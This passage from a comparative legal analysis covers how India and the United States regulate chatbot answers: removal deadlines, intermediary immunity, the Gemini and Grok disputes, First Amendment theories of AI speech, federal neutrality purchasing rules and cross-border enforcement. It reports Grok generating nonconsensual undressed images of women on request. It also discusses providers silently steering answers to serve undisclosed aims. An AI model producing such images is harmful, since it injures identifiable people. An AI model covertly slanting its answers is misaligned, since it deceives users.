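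A provider that isn't an intermediary has no immunity for the answer. As in the EU, prosecutors would still have to prove an offense, including malicious intent for Section 299, and anyone suing for defamation would have to prove their case. The provider would also avoid the duties that the IT Rules impose only on intermediaries, such as the three-hour deadline. Because it has no immunity to lose, a government threat to withdraw immunity would have little effect on it.

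Officials are now also questioning the immunity of ordinary platforms. In September, the government challenged Meta's claim to be an intermediary for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026). In November, Business Standard reported that the government was considering withdrawing blanket protection from platforms whose algorithms rank, promote or suppress posts. Only messaging services that do not interfere with users' content would keep it. The discussions were at an early stage, and the change would require Parliament to amend the Act.

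The officials' reasoning would apply even more strongly to chatbots. One told the newspaper that a platform can't escape liability "if an algorithm decides what a user should be shown". A personalized chatbot uses an algorithm to write the text and fit it to the reader, which is a larger role than choosing between existing posts.

### Removing an answer within three hours

Since November 2025, a removal notice has had to come from a senior officer, state the legal basis and identify the exact location of the content. A social media post has an address, so the platform can find it, disable it in India and record that it has complied. It can also search for identical copies. Removing the post takes seconds, though the three-hour deadline leaves little time to assess whether it is unlawful.

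Removing one chatbot answer doesn't prevent the chatbot from generating a similar one. Suppose a chatbot's memory records that a user strongly dislikes a politician. The chatbot writes the user a harsh essay about the politician, and the user shares the conversation through a link. The provider can disable the link and delete its copy of the essay, but another user with similar views may ask the same question a minute later and get the same accusations in different words. Software that looks for exact copies won't recognize the new version.

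Section 79 requires an intermediary to disable access to the material the notice identifies, so this most naturally covers the stored answer and any public link to it, but not every similar future answer. An official may well expect more, and the general duty to make reasonable efforts under rule 3(1)(b) gives the provider a reason to prevent repeats.

Retraining the model would take much longer than three hours and could change unrelated answers. A provider could instead quickly block certain names or phrases, or adjust a boundary classifier (a separate model that checks answers against legal limits). Such hurried measures tend to block too much. A filter meant to stop one accusation against a politician might also prevent the model from explaining his voting record.

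Personalization also makes complaints harder to investigate, because a new account may not reproduce the reported answer. The company may need the user's saved memories, custom instructions and earlier messages, which raises privacy questions that India's data protection law will govern from May 2027. China's rules are more realistic here because they set no deadline for correcting a model.

### Gemini and the 2024 advisory

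India's best-known dispute over a chatbot's political answer began in February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had called some of his policies fascist. A screenshot spread on X, where users compared the answer with more evasive ones about other politicians. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, wrote that such answers directly violated rule 3(1)(b) and several provisions of the criminal code. Google responded that Gemini might not always be reliable on political topics and current events.

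The minister's claim is doubtful, and no court ruled on it. Gemini attributed the description to critics, and calling a politician's policies fascist is largely an opinion. Article 19(2) doesn't list disrespect for the government as a ground for restricting speech. Chandrasekhar also cited a rule for intermediaries, although Google's own system wrote the answer.

On March 1, 2024, MeitY issued an advisory telling companies to get explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to the Indian public. The ministry also asked them to add labels warning about unreliable output and to report on their compliance within 15 days. Startups and investors objected, and Chandrasekhar said the permission requirement was aimed at large platforms. MeitY dropped both the permission and reporting requirements in a new advisory on March 15.

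The revised version kept the requests to label unreliable output and to prevent AI models from permitting bias or discrimination or threatening the integrity of elections. If "bias" includes political slant, a model that tailors its answers about Modi to each user's politics could conflict with the second request. A company would be safer giving everyone the same neutral answer, but it would give up value personalization on that subject.

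It is unclear whether companies had any legal duty to follow either advisory, but a proposed rule would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's advisories, clarifications and codes of practice. In August 2026 an official said the ministry might notify this rule separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry could then impose something like the 2024 permission requirement without first amending the IT Rules, although a court could still strike it down.

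### The government's inquiries into Grok

In March 2025, Indian users found that Grok would answer them publicly on X with Hindi slang and insults. Many of them had insulted Grok first, and it copied their tone, which was a crude form of adapting to the user. It also made blunt remarks about Modi and other politicians. MeitY contacted X to find out why Grok was responding this way, but officials told reporters that they had not sent the company a formal notice.

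The second inquiry was more serious. Users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it posted the resulting images on X. On January 2, 2026, MeitY gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful content, review Grok's safeguards and report what it had done. The ministry warned that X could lose its immunity under Section 79. According to Indian officials, X acknowledged failings, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. It later restricted some image features by location.

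The ministry had a much stronger legal case in 2026 than it had against Gemini. Sexual images of real people made without their consent can violate several Indian laws, and they harm an identifiable person. The February amendment, which followed within weeks, expressly covers such images.

However, the ministry treated X as an intermediary in its warning without resolving whether Grok's images were third-party content. Users had supplied the photographs and requests, but the company's model had produced the images. Because X cooperated, no court had to decide whose content they were.

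### The Sahyog cases

Indian authorities can use two legal routes to get content removed. Under Section 69A of the IT Act, the central government can order companies to block it on grounds such as national security and public order. Rules from 2009 require a committee to examine each request, except in emergencies, and to try to hear from the author or the intermediary. Someone who defies an order can go to prison for up to seven years.

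Officials can also send a notice under Section 79(3)(b), which covers unlawful content more generally. A company that ignores the notice loses its immunity for that content, though ignoring it isn't a crime in itself. Officials send these notices through an online portal called Sahyog. A cybercrime center under the Home Ministry set it up, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026).

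X challenged the portal in the Karnataka High Court. It argued that Section 79(3)(b) only describes when a company loses immunity and doesn't empower officials to order removals. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* explains that, on this view, the government must use Section 69A and its safeguards.

Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's challenge to the portal in September 2025. He held that X, as a foreign company, couldn't rely on Article 19, which protects only citizens. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2015 that an intermediary needs to act only on a court order or government notice about content that Article 19(2) allows the state to restrict. Nagaprasanna considered that ruling tied to older rules and found the portal lawful. X appealed to a larger bench of the same court. DigiPub, an association of Indian digital news publishers,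 also appealed and, as an Indian association, is better placed than X to raise the rights of citizens.

Neither appeal has produced a ruling. The government asked the Supreme Court to take over four cases from the Karnataka and Bombay high courts, and on July 22, 2026, the Supreme Court suspended proceedings in all four while it considered the request. The government wants it to decide whether Section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). On September 11, the Bombay court indefinitely adjourned its two cases, one of which was brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra, according to Benwal's *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026).

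The suspension applies to the challenges, so officials can keep using the portal. The Gujarat High Court has separately directed X to join the portal, and in August X asked the court to modify that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

If the Karnataka ruling stands, American chatbot providers will also struggle to defend an answer on free speech grounds. An Indian user could claim a right to receive the answer, but would first have to find out that the government had caused the chatbot to refuse.

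### The religious sketch

The table shows how Indian law might apply to several versions of the third test request, the comic sketch that mocks a revered religious figure. The entries are inferences, since no reported Indian judgment deals with such a case.

| Version | Criminal law | SGI rules |
|---|---|---|
| A written sketch in a private chat | Probably no offense, because it is hard to show an intention to outrage believers who will never see it | Don't apply to text |
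| The same text, posted an hour later | Possible offense if the user acted maliciously or promoted hatred | Don't apply, but the platform must obey a removal order within three hours |
| A cartoon | The same as for text, depending on whether the user posts it | Probably don't apply, because nobody would mistake it for a real scene |
| A realistic video of the figure | The same, with more risk if viewers think it is genuine | The provider must block it if it is unlawful and label it otherwise |

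A private request is less protected than in Germany, because Section 299 doesn't expressly require an audience and also covers attempts. The main protection is the requirement of malice. Someone who asks for a sketch to amuse themselves probably lacks malice, but someone who plans to send it to a temple or mosque during a festival may have it.

The user's profile could help either side. A history of enjoying jokes about every religion suggests a taste for irreverence, while months of messages expressing hatred for one community could support a charge of malice. In this case the system only inferred unbelief from joke ratings, which is poor evidence of the user's intent.

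A user may suffer serious consequences even without a conviction, because police can arrest people for these offenses without a warrant. A court, however, needs the government's approval before it can take up the case. A cautious provider might therefore refuse the sketch or offer to mock religious hypocrisy in general. Indian law doesn't clearly require either response in a private chat, so the provider would be applying its own policy.

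### Speed and fairness

The government's main argument for short deadlines is that online harm spreads faster than courts can act. An official told Business Standard that "time is of the essence" with deepfakes and intimate images. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) presents the three-hour limit as part of a wider effort that includes labels, deepfake detection tools and the Sahyog portal. The government also says that most removals in the past two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offenses against women and children.

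Mishra (2026) reported in *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* that government departments asked platforms to remove 244,000 items between March and July 2026, and that state governments made 82% of the requests. The requests covered about 1,600 items a day. If most of these items are scams, a slow procedure for each one would leave many victims unprotected.

Critics reply that the same procedure also removes lawful political speech. *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), by the digital rights group SFLC.in, describes a crackdown on posts while protesters were demanding the chief election commissioner's resignation. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that SFLC.in found most of the content removed after youth protests in May was political. They also describe a film critic whose satirical post about a party's position became unavailable within hours, following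 a request from MeitY.

Surya and Usmani also report that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, compared with 28,000 a year earlier. The 2026 figure is more than 20 times the government's count, which covers all platforms but a slightly different period. One explanation is that Meta also restricts copies and similar posts. The totals don't show how many of the items were unlawful, and a right-to-information request about Sahyog notices went unanswered.

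Users often can't challenge a removal because they don't know who ordered it or why. In *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, Singh reports the same complaint from journalists, activists and political parties. The ministry has started to respond by advising platforms in early December to share removal notices, including the alleged violation, with affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory doesn't cover blocking orders under Section 69A.

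Fast removal is easiest to justify for intimate images, where the victim is identifiable and every hour adds to the harm. It is much harder to justify for satire and political criticism, where legality depends on context and a wrong removal may silence someone during the debate they wanted to join. The three-hour limit applies to both. When legality is unclear, a company will usually remove the post, because keeping an unlawful post risks its immunity, while removing a lawful one risks annoying a user.

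Chatbots would make such errors harder to notice. A person whose post disappears at least knows what they wrote. If a provider responds to an official notice by making its model avoid a subject, users will only see a vaguer answer or a refusal. The December advisory would do little for them because none of their posts was removed.

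## The United States: constitutional protection of speech and its limits

All three test requests are generally lawful in the United States, whether the user keeps the result private or posts it. The First Amendment bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply the same limit to the states and officials. American officials can't use anything like India's fast removal orders against lawful satire. A provider can still refuse all three requests, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies.

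### The narrow exceptions

The Supreme Court lets governments punish a few types of speech, which it defines narrowly:

- incitement, which means speech that aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed;
- true threats, which are serious statements of an intent to commit violence, by a speaker who at least recklessly ignores how others will take them;
- obscenity, which is sexual material that appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

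Governments can also punish defamation, fraud, child sexual abuse material and speech that forms part of another crime.

An essay denying the Holocaust normally fits none of these exceptions. In 2012 the Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals and declined to make falsehood a separate exception. In 1952 it upheld an Illinois law against defaming racial and religious groups. It has never formally overruled that decision, but later rulings in favor of hateful speakers have left the decision with little force. The user's age probably makes no difference. States may keep some sexual material from minors, but in 2011 the Court refused to let California do the same with violent video games, so a rule like Germany's on showing Holocaust denial to minors would probably fail.

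The essay arguing for Taiwan's independence is political advocacy, which gets the strongest protection. As for the religious sketch, the Court held in 1952 that New York could not ban a film for being "sacrilegious".

In rare cases, a user's profile could affect whether speech is lawful. A tirade against a religious group is usually lawful, but it comes closer to incitement if the chatbot knows the user is standing outside the group's temple with a gun. Even then, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone intended the violence.

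### The provider's freedom to refuse

American law permits so much political speech ($L_j$ in the notation of the first section) that company limits ($O_k$) usually determine what a user can get. A user whose chatbot refuses to deny the Holocaust has no constitutional complaint against the provider.

The closest precedent on whether a state could force the provider to write the essay is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned two 2021 state laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained why Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. It reasoned that choosing and ranking posts under a company's own standards is protected editorial activity,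 which a state may not override "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, called this part of the opinion nonbinding.

If the same reasoning covers chatbots, a state could neither require them to include the other side in every essay on Taiwan nor forbid a company from requiring this of its own chatbot. Whether it covers them depends on whether a chatbot's answer counts as the company's expression. One difference is that a model writes the text itself, while Facebook arranges posts that people wrote.

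### Whose right is it?

Suppose a state banned chatbots from denying the Holocaust. A court would first have to decide whose freedom the ban restricted.

The provider could claim to be the speaker or editor. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set alignment objectives and design guardrails. This is plausible for an answer that follows a company policy, such as presenting several views on abortion, but less convincing for a sentence that nobody at the company expected or wanted. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion in *Moody*, where she suggested that relying on AI might weaken the link between a platform's decisions and human expressive choice (LexPlug, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*).

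The user could also be the speaker. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that a chatbot's output often contains human expression because it reflects the user's instructions. A recent Montana case gives some support to people who publish what they make with AI. A political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates in its flyers, and three of the candidates complained under the state's deepfake law. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that a federal judge barred enforcement of the law against the committee and its treasurer in September 2026. The judge found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored to protecting elections. A user who posts a chatbot's essay under their own name is in a similar position, though the ruling has less bearing on unpublished answers.

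Finally, users have a right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The decision rested on the rights of the people receiving the mail, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had rights too. This theory suits chatbots best because it applies even if a model can't be a speaker.

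A federal court in Florida considered these theories in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that a chatbot had caused his death. The company moved to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that it could assert its users' right to receive the "speech" of its chatbots, according to the Free Speech Center. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She said the company had compared its product to protected media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Courthouse News.

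These two findings are in tension, since a right to receive speech does little for the company if there is no speech to receive. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, also finds it unclear what First Amendment role the company has if it claims to be neither the listener nor the publisher. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the ruling a mistake, but the ruling's effect is limited. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that Conway's refusal was tied to the early stage of the case and was not a holding that chatbots don't speak. She let claims about defective design and failure to warn proceed, treating the app as a product for those claims. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

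In March, Lyons (2026) argued in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot answers are protected speech but acknowledged that courts had not settled the question, which remains open. It has since come up in a suit against OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan the shooting, and she has asked a federal court to reject the company's First Amendment defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Even if the defense fails, the ruling may have little relevance to political essays, because practical help with a crime gets much less protection than an opinion.

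### Does personalization weaken the provider's claim?

*Moody* protected feeds that were personalized. Facebook and YouTube selected posts mostly by what each user had liked and watched, but they also applied their own rules on subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The Court expressly declined to address algorithms that respond only to users' behavior, "giving them the content they appear to want", as quoted in JD Supra's *Online Speech Showdown*.

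Lawyers disagree about how much this leaves open. Mondaq's *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* reads the case as protecting the use of algorithms to target content to particular users. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, thinks the case protects only decisions that enforce a platform's own guidelines. The narrower reading takes better account of the Court's reservation, although the Court only postponed the question.

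A chatbot that only maximized each user's satisfaction would be very close to the case the Court set aside. It would write one user an essay supporting Taiwan's independence and the next an essay opposing it, so neither could easily count as the company's message. A chatbot with company limits looks more like Facebook's feed, because the company has decided which views the chatbot will not express for anyone. The limits therefore support the provider's claim to be an editor more than the personalization does.

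One objection is that speechwriters also write opinions they don't hold, and the government can't ban a speech for that reason. But a speech belongs mainly to the politician who gives it, so the comparison supports a chatbot user's claim to be the speaker, especially if the user dictated the position.

The source of the tailoring therefore matters. The table applies the three theories to different ways of producing an answer. Its entries are inferences, since no court has ruled on these cases.

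| How the answer came about | Provider as speaker or editor | User as speaker | User's right to receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions demand Holocaust denial and the model complies | Weak, because the provider only follows instructions | Strong, because the user chose the position | Strong, because the user asked for it |
| The system infers unbelief from joke ratings and writes a harsher sketch | Uncertain, because nobody at the company chose the slant | Weak, because the user never stated a view | Fairly strong, though the user asked for a sketch and not for the slant |
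| A company rule adds a second viewpoint to the Taiwan essay | Strong, because the rule is the company's own standard | Weak, because the user wanted something else | Strong against a government ban, but no help against the company |

*Of Slop and Swarms*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, asks whether the law should protect output that lacks any meaningful human contribution. It considers borrowing a test from copyright law, which generally requires a human author. Under such a test, opinions produced by inferred personalization would be the least likely to be protected, because neither the company nor the user chose them.

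A law against a particular viewpoint would probably still fail, because the right to receive information doesn't depend on who the speaker is. The weakness of providers' own speech claims matters more for laws that don't restrict viewpoints, such as a duty to tell users when an inferred belief has shaped an answer. Users could hardly object that such a rule keeps information from them, so a provider challenging it would have to rely on its own rights. A district court has already refused to suspend a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what their training data includes, and xAI took the case to a federal appeals court, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

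### Section 230 and text the model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main American safe harbor. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The protection is broader than the EU's or India's because a service usually keeps it even after learning that a post is unlawful. It doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

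Section 230 may not protect chatbot companies, because it covers only information provided by "another" information content provider. The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a model writes an essay, the company that built and runs it seems to be at least partly responsible. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics would fall outside Section 230, but the Court did not decide the question.

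A provider has a better argument if the model only repeats someone else's words. If a user pastes in a false accusation and asks the model to check the spelling, the accusation comes from the user. But if the user asks for an essay about a politician they dislike and the model invents a bribery allegation, the provider can't attribute it to anyone else.

A company that argues an answer is its own expression can also undermine its claim to immunity. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied *Moody* to TikTok's personalized recommendations. It reasoned that if the recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity, Section 230 did not protect them as third-party content. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking challenge to her. Other courts have been more willing to grant immunity for recommendation systems, but a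 chatbot provider has a harder case than TikTok because its own system generates the answers, while TikTok recommended videos it had not made.

Losing Section 230 immunity would change little for the three test requests, because an essay about history or Taiwan normally doesn't break the law or defame anyone. Immunity matters much more for false statements about living people, because the law can punish chatbot answers whose content the First Amendment doesn't protect (Lyons, 2026, *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*).

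### Sexual images and product safety

The best-known American disputes of 2026 over AI output concern sexual images and product safety, not whether a chatbot may express an unpopular view.

Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which makes realistic images of a person's intimate parts that the original picture did not show. The law took effect on August 1, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Cortright's *xAI Argues Minnesota's Ban on 'Nudification' Violates the First Amendment* (2026) reports that xAI sued five days earlier, calling the law "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is unsympathetic to the company but also calls the law too broad. Minnesota replies that it wrote the law narrowly to stop the spread of nonconsensual sexual images, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification'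 Ban* (2026).

On September 4 a federal judge declined to suspend the law, so Minnesota can enforce it while the case continues, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. The judge declined mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed to sue. The ruling did not discuss whether the First Amendment challenge was likely to succeed, and xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how far states can regulate AI output.

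Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards from Grok, marketing a "spicy mode" and misleading the public about later restrictions. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation. Grok's developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly to tighten protections and reports offenders to the police.

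Virginia's complaint cites Grok's published system prompt, which told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" don't necessarily mean that a person is underage. The state treats these instructions as design choices and holds the company responsible for them, even though users made the requests. A similar theory would be much harder to apply to political answers. A state could sue a provider that promised not to store political beliefs and then did so, but a suit claiming that the provider's answers were too conservative would face the objection that defeated Texas's reasoning in *Moody*.

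### The federal order on ideological neutrality

The federal government sets political conditions for the AI it buys. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) sets two principles for language models bought by federal agencies. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

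The exception is important for personalization. A federal employee who asks for a one-sided essay has prompted the judgments in it, and custom instructions would probably count as prompting too. An inferred political profile is harder to fit within the exception, because the user never asked for the slant. A provider could argue that the user can readily see the slant if the product shows which memories shaped the answer.

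In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules. Its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests. They may also ask about any changes the vendor made to comply with rules from a government other than the US federal government, which would include changes made for Germany or China. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticizes it in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring too little scrutiny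 of existing contracts.

Agencies have since applied the order unevenly. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued contract templates on October 20, 2026, and that its memo calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, was less strict. Its new clause dropped the ban on partisan judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective, though the government may still test it for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases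 Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

None of this applies to consumer personalization. The OMB memorandum covers models that agencies buy and does not regulate how anyone else uses AI. A consumer can tell ChatGPT to answer as a socialist or a libertarian, and OpenAI breaks no federal neutrality rule by complying. The government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to regulate what companies offer the public, so a law that imposed the same neutrality on all chatbots would be much more vulnerable under *Moody*.

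The order could still affect consumers indirectly. A company that sells to both agencies and the public may prefer to train one model for both, and the government's idea of neutrality could then shape the default answers everyone gets. Users could override those defaults with their own instructions if the company lets them.

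## How a provider decides which country's rules apply and enforces them

A company that offers the same chatbot in Berlin, Shanghai, Mumbai and New York has to work out which country's law applies to each answer and then make the model comply. American companies also face objections from their own government when they apply foreign speech rules to Americans.

### Where each law applies

The EU, China and India regulate online services mainly based on where people use them or where they have effects. The user's nationality matters much less, except in criminal law.

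Article 2 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, covers services offered to people or businesses established or located in the EU, wherever the provider is based. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) explains that the provider needs a "substantial connection to the Union". An office in the EU, a large number of users there, or advertising aimed at a member state is enough. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough by itself. The AI Act can also apply to a foreign provider if people use its system's output in the EU.

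China's Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including foreign ones. Section 75 of India's Information Technology Act instead extends the act to violations that anyone of any nationality commits abroad, if the conduct involves a computer or network in India. An answer delivered to a phone in Mumbai would probably meet that condition.

India and China apply their criminal codes to their citizens anywhere in the world, although Chinese authorities may decide not to pursue offenses with a maximum sentence of three years or less. A Chinese student in Berlin who publishes an essay advocating Taiwan's independence could therefore face prosecution in China, even if the chatbot that wrote it has no users there. The student's legal risk doesn't oblige the chatbot's provider to refuse the request.

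### A German resident in New York

Suppose a woman who lives in Berlin spends two weeks in New York and uses her usual chatbot account there. Her custom instructions match the first test request, and she asks for an essay denying the Holocaust.

She isn't in the EU during the trip, so the DSA probably doesn't cover this answer, although the provider must still follow the DSA for the service it offers in Europe. American law allows the essay, and German law probably does too, as long as she keeps it private. The provider may refuse under its own policy, but no law seems to require it to.

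If she posts the essay from her hotel, she could be prosecuted at home in Germany. Since 2021, Section 5 of Germany's Criminal Code has covered Holocaust denial spread from abroad if people in Germany can see it and it could disturb the public peace. The offender must be German or have their livelihood in Germany, so the rule could apply to her even if she is an American citizen. It would not cover a New Yorker with no ties to Germany.

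When she returns to Berlin, she can still open the essay in her chat history, which is probably lawful. A provider that serves mainland China would have a bigger problem if a Shanghai resident brought home a chat containing the Taiwan essay. Chinese law also covers private chats and requires providers to stop transmitting illegal content they discover. A provider that checks the user's location only when the model writes an answer would miss this problem.

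Data protection law depends less on where the Berlin traveler is. Many American companies serve Europeans through a subsidiary in Ireland, and the GDPR covers data processing in the context of an EU establishment's activities. The GDPR would therefore normally still protect the stored data about her beliefs while she is away.

The provider also has to establish where she is, and the available signals can conflict:

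| Signal | Country it suggests during the trip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address on hotel Wi-Fi | United States | A virtual private network (VPN) can disguise it |
| Internet address on her German phone contract | Often Germany, because the home operator may carry the data | It can be wrong whenever someone travels |
| Billing address or account country | Germany | It shows where she lives, and may be out of date |
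| Satellite positioning on her phone | United States | She has to grant permission, and it reveals much more than a country |

A provider could reasonably use a user's current location for speech limits and her account country for data rights. If the signals conflict, it could apply the stricter law, but it might then write an essay for her while she is on hotel Wi-Fi and refuse the same request once she steps outside.

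### Worldwide removal orders

Authorities sometimes want content removed everywhere, because people can easily reach foreign versions of a website. The leading EU case, *Google v. CNIL*, concerned the "right to be forgotten", which lets people have certain results removed from searches for their name. According to 5RB's *Google v CNIL*, France's data protection authority, CNIL, told Google to remove such results from all of its domain names, and Google refused. CNIL fined the company €100,000 in March 2016.

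The EU's highest court ruled that Google had no general duty to remove search results worldwide. According to the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019), Google had to remove the results from its versions for all member states and discourage people in the EU from reaching them through other versions. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal under their own standards, after weighing privacy against freedom of information. European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) therefore describes the ruling as only "at first glance" appearing to exclude such orders. In 2020, France's highest administrative court annulled the fine that CNIL, the French data protection regulator, had imposed on Google, because French legislation hadn't given CNIL the power to order worldwide removal.

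*Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*, decided nine days after the Google ruling, concerned a Facebook post that called the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "corrupt oaf", among other things. Austrian courts found the post unlawful. The CJEU held that EU law allowed a court to order Facebook to remove identical statements, and equivalent ones whose message was essentially unchanged. It also held that the order could apply worldwide, within the limits of international law.

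The two judgments are compatible because EU law permits worldwide removal in some cases but does not require it. Since then, Article 9 of the DSA (text in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 4 — 10)*) has required member states to limit an order's territorial scope to what is "strictly necessary to achieve its objective". Under the preamble, an order should normally apply only in the country that issued it, unless the content breaks EU law directly or the rights at stake require more.

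The Glawischnig-Piesczek judgment would be hard to apply to a personalized chatbot. Facebook only had to look for equivalent statements it could identify without making its own legal assessment. A chatbot might repeat an accusation against a politician in a satirical sketch for one user and in a qualified argument for another, and someone would have to judge whether the message was still the same. The judgment also concerned a company hosting another person's words, and a chatbot provider may not count as a host for text its model writes.

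In 2019 the Delhi High Court ordered platforms to remove certain videos about the yoga teacher Baba Ramdev worldwide if they were uploaded from India, but only to block them in India if they were uploaded from abroad. The platforms appealed. A rule based on the place of upload is hard to apply to chatbots, because a user in Delhi may request an answer that a server in Virginia generates.

### American resistance to foreign speech rules

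American courts resisted foreign speech orders long before chatbots existed. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. An American district court declared the order unenforceable under the First Amendment, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2006 without settling that question. Since 2010 the federal SPEECH Act has barred American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that conflict with First Amendment standards. Neither the Yahoo case nor the Act protects an American company's staff or revenue in the country that issues the order.

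The Trump administration has also pressured the companies themselves. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to large technology companies about the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act. He warned that censoring Americans to comply with foreign demands could break Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. He argued that users might be deceived because they don't expect a company to censor them "to appease a foreign power", particularly if it doesn't tell them. He also suggested that applying a foreign country's legal requirements to people outside that country could itself be unfair.

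Ferguson worried that companies have an incentive to use the same policy everywhere because it simplifies their work. He asked them to arrange meetings with his office by August 28. The letter is a regulator's warning and doesn't establish that any company broke the law.

His legal theory is strongest if a company promises Americans that it follows only American law but secretly applies a German rule, and weaker if the company openly adopts that rule as its own policy. A company rule against Holocaust denial is the kind of editorial choice that *Moody* appears to protect, even if German law prompted the company to consider it. A provider could therefore adopt a foreign legal limit as its own worldwide policy, as long as it doesn't mislead users about it.

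In a July 2026 press release, the FTC applied similar reasoning to AI, announcing a proposed policy statement that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort AI outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims (FTC, 2026). A presidential order had directed the agency to address changes that developers make in response to state laws (Inside Privacy, 2026). The press release mentions Colorado's AI law but no foreign one. However, a passage quoted by Techdirt lists compliance with state law as only one of "various reasons" a company might steer its outputs, so the reasoning could easily extend to changes made to comply with German or Chinese rules.

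The draft lets a company avoid deception by disclosing that its model puts other objectives ahead of what users asked for or would expect. This rule could apply to a personalized chatbot that silently softens an American user's essay on Taiwan to satisfy Chinese regulators. A notice such as "we apply these limits in every country" might be enough to prevent a charge of deception, but the user would probably still be dissatisfied.

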